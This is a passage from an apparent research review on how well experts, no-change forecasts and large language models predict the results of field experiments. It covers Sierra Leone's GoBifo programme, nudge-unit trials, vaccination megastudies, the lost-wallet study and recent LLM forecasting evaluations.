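where *U* is the variance due to chance in the source study. Even with no chance error, copying is better only if ρ is above 0.5. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 SD across places and the source study has a standard error of 0.05 SD, ρ has to be above 0.625. When the two settings have nothing in common, copying one study gives at least twice the squared error of using the average.

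A forecaster can do better than either by combining them. If the source study is very precise, the best forecast is

average effect + ρ × (source effect − average effect),

and its expected squared error is *V*(1 − ρ²). With ρ at 0.5, that is 0.75*V*, compared with *V* for copying the source or using the average.

An expert adds a judgement of ρ, or how alike two settings are in whatever drives the effect. For groups of online workers pressing keys, ρ was close to 1 and the experts guessed too low. For two countries trying the same kind of programme, ρ may often be well below 1, and experts who doubted similarity as much might then be about right. The no-change forecast is harder to beat in fields where effects vary little between settings, so whether experts beat it depends as much on the field as on the experts.

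### The same villages seven years later

In 2005 the government of Sierra Leone, with support from the World Bank, began a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio). It gave each participating village about $5,000 for small projects such as latrines and community centres, and about six months of help with including women and young people in decisions. In *Long Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2021) compared 118 villages chosen at random to take part with 118 that were not chosen. They measured the effects in 2009 and again in 2016.

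The researchers asked 126 experts to forecast the results before analysing the new data. The group included policymakers in Sierra Leone, staff of international aid agencies, economists and political scientists who had studied such programmes, and economics students in Sierra Leone and in richer countries. A randomly chosen part of the group learned the 2009 results before forecasting.

| Outcome (SD) | Effect in 2009 | Experts' average forecast for 2016 | Effect in 2016 |
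|---|---|---|---|
| Local infrastructure and economic activity | 0.298 | 0.218 | 0.204 |
| Local institutions | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.062 |

For infrastructure, the experts clearly beat the no-change forecast. They expected the benefits to fade and missed the actual effect by about 0.01 SD, while copying the 2009 effect would have missed it by 0.09 SD. Predicting this decline probably didn't take special knowledge of Sierra Leone, since aid projects often fall into disrepair. Casey and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which nearly half of the wells built by a European donor had stopped working within a decade. The answer scale ran only from −0.5 to +0.5 SD, which may also have helped by keeping forecasts low.

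The pooled figure combines forecasts that differed considerably, with those for infrastructure ranging from zero to 0.5 SD. It also combines effects that faded at different speeds. In 2009, villages in the programme were 40 percentage points more likely than other villages to have a development committee, but by 2016 the gap had fallen to 17 points. The improvement in the stock and quality of public facilities had not detectably shrunk by then.

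For institutions, such as trust and participation in village decisions, the experts' forecast and the no-change forecast were each off by about 0.03 SD. This comparison is shaky, because the 2009 figure includes household surveys that the researchers couldn't afford to repeat. On the questions they asked in the same way both times, the effect was 0.086 in 2009 and 0.064 in 2016, so the no-change forecast would have been slightly more accurate than the experts. From 2010, about half of the participating villages also received a further $1,300 each, so the experts were forecasting the effect of a somewhat larger programme as well as the passage of time.

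Casey and colleagues are among the few to compare forecasts from people who live in a place with forecasts from people who study it. Policymakers and students in Sierra Leone did worse, expecting the programme to improve institutions by about 0.25 SD, four times the actual effect. Policymakers and students in richer countries were roughly right on average. Academics were too pessimistic, and 11 of the 23 predicted an effect of exactly zero.

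That doesn't prove local knowledge is useless. Some of the Sierra Leonean policymakers knew GoBifo from their own work and might have wanted it to succeed, so we can't tell how much of their forecasts reflected knowledge rather than hope. But the local students were just as optimistic, and they presumably had less at stake. The four researchers, who had studied these villages for over a decade, forecast 0.147 SD for infrastructure and 0.008 for institutions. Both were further from the actual results than the pooled forecasts.

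Local experts did badly even on a question that should have suited them better. District councils were offering grants of $2,500 for village projects, and villages had to write a fairly technical three-page proposal to compete. The experts expected 42% of villages without the programme to apply, and one thought the sum was too small for most to bother. But 98% applied, and every expert in every group had forecast a figure well below that. They had no earlier results to copy, so they had to work out how villagers would see the offer, and there is no no-change forecast to compare with theirs.

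### Learning from trials in other countries

Policymakers usually have to combine several studies from other countries. In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues (2018) tested how well policymakers do this. The test used Metaketa, a project in which separate teams try the same kind of intervention in different countries. The first round had six field experiments, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Shortly before an election, each gave voters information about how their politicians had performed. None found much effect on whether or how people voted.

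The researchers invited people who work on democracy and governance to a half-day event in Washington, and 55 took part. Participants heard how all six experiments worked but not what they found, and each then received one as their "unseen" study. They predicted whether bad news about a politician had produced a significant rise, a significant fall or no significant change in that politician's vote and in turnout. They then went to four talks in random order and repeated their predictions after each one. One talk gave the results of a single Metaketa study, and another combined the results of the five studies other than the participant's unseen one. A third described an influential earlier study from Brazil, outside the project, in which mayors lost many votes because audits exposed corruption. The fourth contained no results.

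| Share predicting no significant effect | Before the talks | After all four talks |
|---|---|---|
| On votes for the politician | 27% | 71% |
| On turnout | 44% | 88% |

The talks moved the predictions a long way in the right direction. Participants also paid attention to what each study had measured. The earlier Brazilian study, which hadn't measured turnout, made their predictions about votes worse but didn't change those about turnout. These findings are more encouraging than those of the Pakistani phone-message trial, where self-declared experts seemed to ignore the pilot's results.

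The audience may still have given too much weight to one striking result. The Brazilian study moved predictions about votes away from the right answer by more than the combined evidence from five trials moved them towards it. Nellis and colleagues had also hoped that five trials together would persuade people more than one alone. The estimates were in that direction, but with fewer than 50 people in each comparison, the difference was clear for only one of the six outcomes, the share of an imaginary budget that participants would spend on informing voters.

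The no-change forecast, copying the result of any other Metaketa trial, would have been right every time here, while 29% of the participants were still wrong about votes at the end. Someone convinced that informing voters never works would also have had a perfect score, without learning anything from the talks. Testing whether policymakers can judge differences between countries would require trials with different results, so that participants had to work out which of the earlier countries the unseen one resembled.

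## From laboratory and pilot to the field

The studies in the previous section changed the people, the period or the place, but mostly compared results from similar kinds of study. Governments and companies often have to generalise further, from a laboratory experiment, a survey or a small trial to the everyday behaviour of thousands or millions of people. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, call this the scale-up problem, and write that judgements about it often rest on "blind faith".

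### Nudges in journals and in government

Nudges, such as reminders and simpler letters, leave people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges in two sets of randomised trials. One set came from 26 academic papers, which tested 74 nudges on about 505,000 people. The other came from the two American nudge units whose trials Bowen later used. It included unpublished trials and covered 241 nudges in 126 trials, with 23.5 million people.

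DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people to forecast the average effect in each set. The effects are in percentage points.

| | Academic papers | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of 66 academics | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Median forecast of 28 nudge-unit practitioners | 3.3 | 1.95 |
| Actual average effect | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The academics predicted the nudge units' result much better than a forecast that simply repeated the published average. That forecast would have been off by 7.3 percentage points, while the median academic was off by 2.6. The comparison slightly overstates the academics' skill, because the units were not repeating the published nudges and few people would have expected identical effects.

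The practitioners' forecast for the nudge units missed by less than 0.6 points, probably because they knew the nudge units' trials and not because they understood how those trials differed from the ones in the papers. Their median forecast for the nudge units was 59% of their median forecast for the papers. The academics' figure was 57%, and the true figure was 16%. In their *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"*, DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group extrapolated too much from the trials it knew best. On this evidence, the practitioners were no better than the academics at judging the difference between the two settings.

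Experienced forecasters may have overestimated the nudge units' effects by less because experience makes people more pessimistic about nudges, not because they judged the units better. Experienced academics also gave lower forecasts for the published papers. Those who had run at least five trials expected 6.4 points on average, while those who had run one or none expected 8.4, closer to the actual 8.7. Such pessimism would improve forecasts only where effects are small.

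### Why the published effects were larger

The typical academic trial was too small to detect the effects that the nudge units found. Researchers usually measure a trial's sensitivity by the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate becomes statistically significant at 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.7 times that effect.

The median academic nudge treatment had 484 participants, which gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 percentage points. An estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. The median nudge-unit treatment had 10,006 participants, enough for the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 points, and an estimate of about 0.6 was significant. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, an academic trial of median size will usually miss it, and any significant positive estimate will be at least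 three times the true effect.

This matters if journals mostly contain significant results. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be written up and published as one with a significant result. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in the academic papers from 8.7 points to 3.9. Sixteen of the nudge-unit trials also became papers, apparently with similar selection, but their average effect was only 1.0 point. Selection had raised this average only slightly because the trials' estimates were precise.

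Optimism may also be self-reinforcing. A researcher who expects a 7-point effect has no reason to recruit ten thousand people. A small trial can produce a significant result only if its estimate is large, and the next researcher reads that estimate in a journal. DellaVigna and Linos found some support for the idea that researchers choose sample sizes based on the effects they expect, since academics' forecasts matched the size of effect that their trials could detect. They also note that academics divided their smaller samples among more treatments, so a shortage of participants can't fully explain the trials' low statistical power.

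The nudges differed too. Academics delivered 28% of theirs in person, compared with less than 1% for the nudge units, and tested more nudges about the environment, which had large effects. Adjusting for such features, without correcting for publication bias, closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two sets, while adjusting only for the trials' precision closed all of it.

These shares add up to more than the whole gap because they overlap. In-person nudges tend to have small samples, so their large average effects may be real or may come from selective publication. A model that included both explanations attributed 77% of the gap to publication bias and 20% to the nudges' features, with standard errors of 19 and 11 percentage points. DellaVigna and Linos had written in a 2020 version of the paper that publication bias could account for the entire gap.

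This calculation explains why the published effects were larger, but not why the academics' forecasts were wrong. Their median forecast for the nudge units was 4.0 points, almost exactly the published average after correction for publication bias. They may have allowed for that bias but forgotten that governments use weaker nudges. Or they may have believed the published results and lowered their forecasts a lot for other reasons. Among academic trials, the survey asked only about published ones. Asking also about the average effect in all academic trials, published or not, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

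### Two megastudies

Academic papers and government trials rarely test their nudges on the same outcome, so a forecaster has to compare, for example, a letter about unpaid fines with a poster about recycling. A megastudy avoids this problem. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines it as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one large sample, using the same objective outcome.

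The gym programmes described earlier were part of a megastudy that Katherine Milkman and colleagues published in 2021. *Megastudies*, a review of the method, reports that 30 scientists from 15 American universities designed the programmes, which ran for four weeks with 61,293 gym members. One of the most successful offered a small reward for returning after a missed workout. It raised weekly visits by up to 27%, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*.

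Bowen found that the 90 practitioners who forecast the results overestimated all 53 programmes. Every overestimate was statistically significant, even after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The practitioners expected too much of the whole field, not just of a few attractive ideas.

In the autumn of 2020, the flu-vaccination study, *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to receive one of 22 text reminders or no message. Different reminders included jokes, statements that vaccination was becoming more common, or requests to reply with a promise to get a flu shot.

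In the group that received no message, 29.4% of patients got a flu shot at a Walmart pharmacy within about three months, according to The Communication Initiative's summary. The texts raised this by 2.0 percentage points on average, and all of them produced significant increases. The most effective one, which was also among the plainest, told patients that they could get a flu shot at Walmart, and three days later that one was "waiting for you". It raised vaccination by 2.9 points, or 2.7 after a correction for the luck that usually inflates the top result when many messages are compared.

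Neither the expert nor the lay forecasters expected that message to work best. Milkman and colleagues suggest that it worked because people value things more when they feel they already own them, or because it made getting the vaccine sound quick and easy. Behavioural scientists already knew both ideas well, but they had no way to tell that these ideas would increase vaccination more than jokes or promises would.

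### How well could anyone have ranked them?

The experts can reasonably argue that nobody can reliably rank effects that are small and close together. In the gym study, the average effect was one-sixth of a visit a week. The square of that is 0.028, and the average squared effect was about 0.03, so the standard deviation between programmes was less than about 0.1 visits a week. Forecasters therefore had to rank programmes that typically differed by no more than about one visit every ten weeks. *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023) points out that such effects are hard to detect even in a study of this size.

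Sampling noise limits how well even a forecaster who knew every treatment's true effect could score. By the rule for noisy correlations in the previous section, the expected correlation between the true effects and the results is about the square root of the share of the variance in results that comes from real differences between treatments.

In the flu study, each message went to roughly 30,000 people, so each group's vaccination rate has a standard error of about 0.27 points. Chance variation in the no-message group doesn't matter here because it shifts all 22 estimates equally. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest correlation anyone could expect between forecasts and measured effects would be about 0.88. With only 484 people per message, the median for academic treatments, it would be about 0.23.

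Noise is therefore a good explanation for poor rankings in small trials, but a weak one in the flu study. It better explains the failure to identify the most effective message. If the best message were truly 0.2 points better than the next best, it would score higher than that message only about 70% of the time, and it would also have to beat the other 20.

The evidence on the nudge units is also too limited to show whether experts can rank treatments. Each forecaster in DellaVigna and Linos's survey saw the details of three of 14 nudges. The median forecasts rose with the actual effects, but not significantly (*t* = 1.39, or a correlation of about 0.37 in a simple regression). With 14 nudges, a correlation has to exceed 0.53 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.5 would be missed more than half the time. The result is compatible with both no skill and useful skill. Experienced and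 inexperienced forecasters did about equally well.

Researchers had also done some forecasting before the flu study began. Duckworth and Milkman report that scientists submitted more than 30 designs, and that the organisers chose nine partly by how much impact they expected each to have. Some designs included several messages. If the organisers had any skill at forecasting, they removed some of the weakest ideas, which would have made the remaining ones harder to rank. A fair test of expert judgement would include some of the rejected designs.

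Failing to rank the messages also made little difference. A pharmacy that picked one of the 22 at random would have gained 2.0 points on average, compared with about 2.7 from the best message, so most of the benefit came from sending any reminder at all.

The forecasts of effect size were still poor. Bowen calculated the error of an "oracle", the best possible prediction given the trial's results, to show how much error was unavoidable. For the gym study, the oracle's squared error rounded to 0.00, compared with 6.02 for the practitioners. Overestimates like these can also distort policy. Bowen cites a study in which policymakers supported a carbon tax less when a nudge was also available, and moved back towards the tax when they learned how little the nudge would achieve.

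### Field results, stated intentions and favourite ideas

If expert judgement is weak, an organisation might instead rely on earlier field trials or a quick online survey. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (2024), Saccardo and colleagues compared these three sources of ideas. They ran three randomised trials, with 314,824 participants in total, of text messages encouraging COVID-19 boosters. One trial used messages that had raised vaccination rates in earlier field studies. Another used messages that had made people in an online study more likely to say they would get vaccinated. The third used approaches that scientists and non-experts had favoured.

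The field-tested approaches worked again. Reminders raised booster uptake, and so did wording that, like the winning flu message, suggested the vaccine already belonged to the patient. Ideas that had done well in surveys of intentions or predictions, such as offering the booster with a flu shot or correcting misconceptions, had no detectable benefit beyond that of a simple reminder.

A no-change forecast based on field evidence was therefore right about the direction of the effect, even though the participants had already seen a great deal of vaccination messaging. An online survey is less similar to the field setting. Saying you will get a booster takes almost no effort, but a patient has to find the time and turn up. A message that corrects a false belief might change survey answers without helping anyone make an appointment.

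The comparison was uneven, however, because the field-tested messages had already done well in one real trial, and in a similar setting, since the earlier studies also involved texts to patients about vaccines. The favoured ideas had to improve on a reminder that already worked, which is harder than improving on no message. Each source also supplied different messages, so the trials can't separate the quality of the source from the quality of the few ideas it happened to supply. Still, they give an organisation a reason to prefer a message with a field record over one that experts merely like.

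### The lost wallets

In the nudge studies, the experts usually predicted correctly that treatments would help but misjudged how much. In the lost-wallet experiment mentioned earlier (Cohn and colleagues, 2019), experts got the direction of the effect wrong. Research assistants handed the wallets to staff at places such as hotels, banks and post offices. The pattern is clearer in the forecast for a smaller sum, about $13.

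| Money in the wallet | Economists' forecast | Forecast after removing average error | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 55% | 39% |
| About $13 | 69% | 55% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 52% | 66% |

The forecasts were 14 points too high on average. Subtracting 14 points from each removes this shared optimism, but the corrected forecasts miss by 16, 2 and 14 points. They still imply that money makes no difference or slightly discourages honesty, when each increase in the sum made people more likely to return the wallet.

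Shrinking the forecasts toward zero doesn't help either. The economists forecast that $94 would lower the return rate by 3 points. Halving that forecast gives a drop of 1.5 points, but the true effect was an increase of 27 points. The correlation between their three forecasts and the results is about −0.76. Someone choosing between the treatments would have done better to reverse the economists' ranking, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

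The economists expected more honesty than Cohn and colleagues found in two cases out of three, so they were not cynical about people. They misjudged how the money would affect behavior. In a standard economic model, a larger sum is more tempting. Cohn and colleagues argue that people also care about the owner and don't want to think of themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet feels more like stealing when it holds more money. An economist could include all these motives in a model and still get the answer wrong by giving temptation too much weight.

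The wallet study is famous partly because the experts were so wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such reversals happen. But it shows that experts who have correctly predicted the direction of past effects, though not their size, can still get the direction wrong when the theory behind their forecast fails.

### Separating the explanations

The wallet results also help distinguish wrong theory from the other explanations for experts' errors. Forecasters who have read exaggerated results should overestimate effects, usually in the right direction. Poor delivery and competing demands on attention should weaken a real effect. None of these would normally lead someone to predict a small negative effect when the true one is large and positive, but a wrong theory can. A wrong theory can also produce ordinary overestimates, so a correct prediction of the sign in the gym or flu study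 doesn't rule it out.

There is good evidence that publication bias makes the literature misleading, but the evidence that it misled the forecasters is less direct. Academics, who presumably read more journals, overestimated the nudge units' effects more than practitioners did. But practitioners also had more experience of field trials and had chosen a different career, and the survey recruited both groups through email lists and Twitter, so reading habits are only one of several possible causes of the gap.

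The effect of weaker delivery is harder to isolate. Academics and nudge-unit staff rated how close their trials came to the design they had wanted, on a scale from 1 (vastly different) to 5 (exactly the same). Academics gave an average of 4.0 and nudge-unit staff 3.0. Trials closer to the ideal design had somewhat larger effects, but the relationship was not significant. The absence of academics also does not seem to explain why government trials have disappointing results. The federal unit's trials with university faculty had an average effect of 0.98 points, about the same as that unit's trials overall and less than the 1.70 points of the other unit, which used its own staff.

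But the nudges' features may be part of delivery. A government that wants to reach a million people will send letters because it can't send trained visitors to them all. DellaVigna and Linos acknowledge that some of the differences between their two sets of nudges may be part of going to scale. So the same 20% of the gap could count as "different nudges" or "weaker delivery", and their data don't show which label is right.

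Differences between the people in the two settings are a better-documented cause. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) combines 123 earlier nudge trials, covering over 20 million people, with two large trials of messages encouraging COVID-19 vaccination. It finds that nudges tend to have smaller effects on people who were unlikely to act without a nudge than on people who were moderately likely to. A reminder can prompt someone who was close to booking an appointment, but will seldom persuade someone who had no intention of going. A forecaster who knows how likely people in the target setting are to act without a nudge can account for this difference by using that likelihood as the effect modifier in the transport formula.

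What researchers count also matters. *Scaling Nudges* finds smaller effects when the outcome is broader, because a narrow measure can include behaviour that has only moved from one place to another. The flu study counted shots at Walmart pharmacies. Suppose a text brings 20 more patients per thousand to Walmart, but 5 of them would otherwise have gone to a different pharmacy. Walmart's records would show a gain of 2.0 points, while vaccination would have risen by only 1.5. A health department that expected vaccination to rise by 2.0 points would expect too much, even if its patients responded exactly as Walmart's did. Knowing more about its patients would not correct the error, which comes from how the outcome was defined.

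The idea that forecasters overlook competing demands on attention remains mostly a conjecture. If they forget about work schedules and the weather, as Bowen suggests, that would explain why they overestimated all 53 gym programmes, but so would having read studies that exaggerate effects. To separate these explanations, researchers could give forecasters the same corrected summary of past results and ask a random half to list the other influences on gym attendance before forecasting. If making the list lowered their forecasts, they had probably been neglecting those influences. Testing the effect of delivery requires a field experiment in which a small research team and a government office send the same nudge to comparable people, and forecasters predict both results.

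## AI models as a yardstick for human experts

A large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can forecast an experiment's result from its written plan. Its training covers a lot of published research but gives it no first-hand knowledge of the participants, staff or place, so its accuracy shows how much of a result is predictable without that knowledge. Comparing experts with a no-change forecast removes the credit they get for copying the source result, and using a model instead also removes much of the credit they get for knowing the literature. If people who know a setting can't beat the model, either their extra knowledge doesn't help or they aren't using it well.

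Few studies have compared model and human predictions on new scenarios. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had done so, and that study was an early version of the largest comparison so far.

### Simulating the participants

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of a hypothetical American and the text that one group of participants had read, and asked how that person would answer the survey question. They repeated this for many hypothetical people and each version of the text, then compared the average answers instead of asking GPT-4 to forecast the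 effects directly.

Suppose the simulated people rate a carbon tax at 62 out of 100 after a neutral text and 68 after a persuasive one. The predicted effect is 6 points. If real people would rate it at 50 and 56, the model's ratings are 12 points too high, but its predicted effect is exactly right.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when the model's training data ended. But according to the economist Steve Bickley, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

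This exaggeration made GPT-4's predictions much less accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 comparisons that the original researchers had made hypotheses about. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual effects, but its squared error was only 10% lower than if it had predicted zero every time. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions for each experiment, using a slope estimated from the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%.

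These two percentages show how close GPT-4 came to losing to zero. As with the five nudges, forecasts beat zero only if *b*, the multiplier that best rescales them, is above one-half. The original forecasts reduce the squared error in proportion to 2*b* − 1, and forecasts multiplied by *b* reduce it in proportion to *b*². Setting

(2*b* − 1)/*b*² = 0.10/0.66

gives a *b* of about 0.52. Had GPT-4 exaggerated slightly more, it would have joined the behavioural scientists whose forecasts were less accurate than zero.

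A correction that works on average, such as halving a model's predicted effects, can still fail in a particular case. Shao and colleagues used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, to simulate an experiment that told Americans how many of their fellow citizens want people to fight global warming. The message changed real participants' beliefs about social norms by 0.351 SD but simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065 SD, so halving the predicted effect would have made the prediction worse.

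Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they had for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. The experts' similar performance suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the small, similar effects that megastudies often compare. It could also mean that the experts and the model lacked the same knowledge of these settings.

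Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Averaging two forecasts can cancel some of their errors even if neither forecaster has special knowledge of the setting, so the improvement doesn't prove that people knew something the model didn't.

### An early tie with the experts

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier comparison between researchers and AI models, using 24 effects from a study of anger at work. Participants in that study rated a professional on six traits, such as warmth and dominance, after seeing that person react to an incident either angrily or not. The pooled forecasts of 119 researchers had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.89 for the average of 50 forecasts from GPT-4, but only 0.07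 for the older GPT-3.5.

The 24 effects covered every combination of the six traits, the professional's gender and the participant's gender. Lippert and colleagues explain that gender made little difference, so the high correlations came largely from differences between the traits. A forecaster could score well by knowing that anger makes people seem more dominant and less warm. The researchers had expected a backlash against angry women that mostly didn't appear, but this mistake hardly lowered their correlation.

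Ranking the effects didn't require a specialist either. Lippert and colleagues also recruited two groups from a university subject pool, mostly students, whose pooled forecasts had correlations of 0.92 and 0.84 before they received any help. The students were less accurate about the sizes of the effects, with squared errors of 0.13 and 0.17 for their pooled forecasts, against 0.02 for the researchers and 0.03 for GPT-4. So the researchers knew something about effect sizes that the students didn't, but GPT-4 could provide most of that knowledge.

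### Forecasts from a study's written plan

Vivalt gave newer models a more varied task. She looked for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose researchers had registered a plan in advance and first released results in 2026. Two AI models wrote and reviewed questions using only the plans. One question was how much new pricing terms would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something.

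The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most had no matching result in the finished paper. After Vivalt removed poor matches and results that she couldn't convert to SD units, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The models answered them from the plans, without access to the web. For each question, they gave an average forecast and a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time.

The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Vivalt therefore scored it only on papers released from May onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers.

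| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Average error (SD) | Mean squared error | Mean squared error without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Zero | – | – | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column covers the 538 questions for which Vivalt had standard errors. On those questions, chance variation in the trials accounted for nearly two-fifths of Astra's squared error. The forecast based on other papers also had an advantage, since it used results that nobody would have known when the trials began.

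Most of Astra's errors were small, but some were large. The square of its median error is about 0.003, a seventh of its mean squared error. A few papers that the models forecast badly account for much of the total squared error.

The calibration slope was 0.86 for both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. These forecasts needed far less shrinking than GPT-4's simulations. Better models may explain the difference, but Vivalt also asked the models for effects directly and used different studies.

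The models estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six that Vivalt tested, the 80% ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results, though GPT-5.1's contained only 65%. Errors also tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. A ministry could therefore use wide ranges to identify where a pilot or a conversation with local staff would be most useful.

Vivalt collected no human forecasts on the same questions, so her study can't show whether Astra is more accurate than economists. She compared the models with meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Using her older database of development programmes, she predicted each study's result from other studies of the same type of programme and outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD and the mean squared error was 0.095, both much larger than Astra's. But the older studies differed from those Astra forecast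 and had larger effects. When she rescaled those effects to a similar size, the meta-analyses' mean squared error fell to 0.035, and Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

### Could the models have known the results?

A model that had seen a result in its training data could repeat it without forecasting. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures in seminar abstracts, slides, academic websites and the press, and dropped a whole paper if any of its findings had appeared early enough to be in the training data. She also told the models to report any result they recognised. They reported none from the papers she kept, but recognised some from papers she had already excluded.

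The scores of older models also suggest that leaked results did not drive the accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in August 2025, had a squared error of 0.0226 on the papers released from May, compared with 0.0213 for Astra. If leaks had driven the accuracy, a model trained on more recent data should have had a larger advantage. Vivalt also removed up to ten of the 21 papers, starting with those that each model had forecast best, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

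A study's plan can also legitimately contain part of the answer. For example, the plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing-home admissions reported differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from a pilot. A model could copy figures like these, which would amount to forecasting no change from the pilot. Of Astra's 862 questions, 611 came from three papers with pilot findings. On the other 251, Astra's squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for a forecast of zero, so its success didn't depend on copying pilots.

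### Field experiments that models get wrong

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, such as "housing vouchers reduce employment", an AI model wrote a reversed version and a version saying there was no relationship. GPT-4o then read a description of the experiment and chose among the three. It answered each question 20 times and was right 78% of the time.

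Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but that may be too low a standard. If most published conclusions report an effect, someone who ignored the "no relationship" option and guessed between the other two would be right about half the time. The test also didn't cover the size of effects.

The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so taking the most common of its 20 answers on each would still leave at least 18% wrong. Like the economists in the lost-wallet study, the model sometimes got the direction wrong, and averaging couldn't fix that.

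Chen and colleagues suggest that the failures involve complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the evidence is weak. The topic and tone of a conclusion explained between 2% and 8% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model and prompt. For the most accurate version, the figure was 2%, which could easily have been due to chance. So nobody could use these topics to tell in advance which forecasts to distrust.

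Memorization is also harder to rule out here than in Vivalt's study. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o did best on papers published in 2024, after its training data ended. But economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so the model could have seen some of those results in earlier drafts.

### What first-hand knowledge could add

These results may mean that knowing the setting adds little to a good general knowledge of research. Human forecasts give this some support, since specialists on the SSPP were no more accurate than other forecasters, and local forecasters in Sierra Leone did worse than outsiders. Vivalt's sample included a savings experiment in Kenya, a Khan Academy programme in India and lessons with Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone, so the models' success was not limited to American surveys.

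But a written plan already contains some of the researchers' first-hand knowledge of the setting, so a model's accuracy may partly reflect their judgement. They choose a programme they think suits the place, and may describe how people there behave without it. Vivalt found that the models tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, though studies with longer plans may simply be more predictable.

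Astra's forecasts could also be improved. With sampling noise removed, their squared error was still 38% of that for a forecast of zero. Extra knowledge could remove at most this remaining error, some of which probably comes from things nobody could have known. Because a few papers account for so much of the error, local knowledge might greatly improve a few forecasts while adding nothing to most. It might have greatly improved the forecast for No Lean Season, for example, if the plan had not mentioned the loan officers' targets.

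The models may instead do well because these studies resemble earlier published ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that models performed much worse when simulating 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models missed the average effects by about 9 percentage points, compared with just over 4 for regressions fitted to human data. They were least accurate on environmental actions, as opposed to beliefs. The correlation between beliefs and actions was only 0.11 among real participants, but at least 0.39 in the simulations. The models seem to have predicted that a message that changes beliefs would also change behaviour.

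Li and Ji used small, older models, so current ones may make this mistake less often. Their study also shows that realistic answers are poor evidence of accurate effects. Giving the models examples from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic but made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

Skill at forecasting events may not carry over to predicting results in new settings either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best models are now about as accurate as elite human forecasters, although Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024. Someone who wants to move a programme to a new city needs to forecast the difference it would make there. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier,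 models did significantly worse on conditional ("if") questions than on ordinary ones. But Vivalt's results suggest that newer models can forecast causal effects, at least in trials with detailed plans.

None of these studies gave a model the result from one place and scored its forecast of how the effect would change in another. The effects of development programmes vary between places and, as with the SSPP record, forecasts that are accurate across different programmes may not be accurate about how one programme's effect varies. The results support the first reading for familiar programmes with detailed plans, but they don't show that local knowledge is unimportant for predicting whether an effect will hold in a new place.

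Local data may sometimes be a better supplement than local experts. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measured how many people's data a standard statistical method needed to match the accuracy of a language model's predictions about American households. The method needed about 600 people for home ownership but only about 20 for hourly wages. The model was predicting people's circumstances rather than treatment effects, but a transport calculation needs such facts about the target population. For some of them, a small local survey could be more useful than the model's predictions.

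## Predicting the results of AI research

AI researchers usually have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it, because running every experiment would cost too much. If they can't predict results in a familiar test environment, there is less reason to trust their predictions about a new one. Judging an untested idea differs from predicting whether a known result will hold in a new setting, though, because there is no earlier result to start from.

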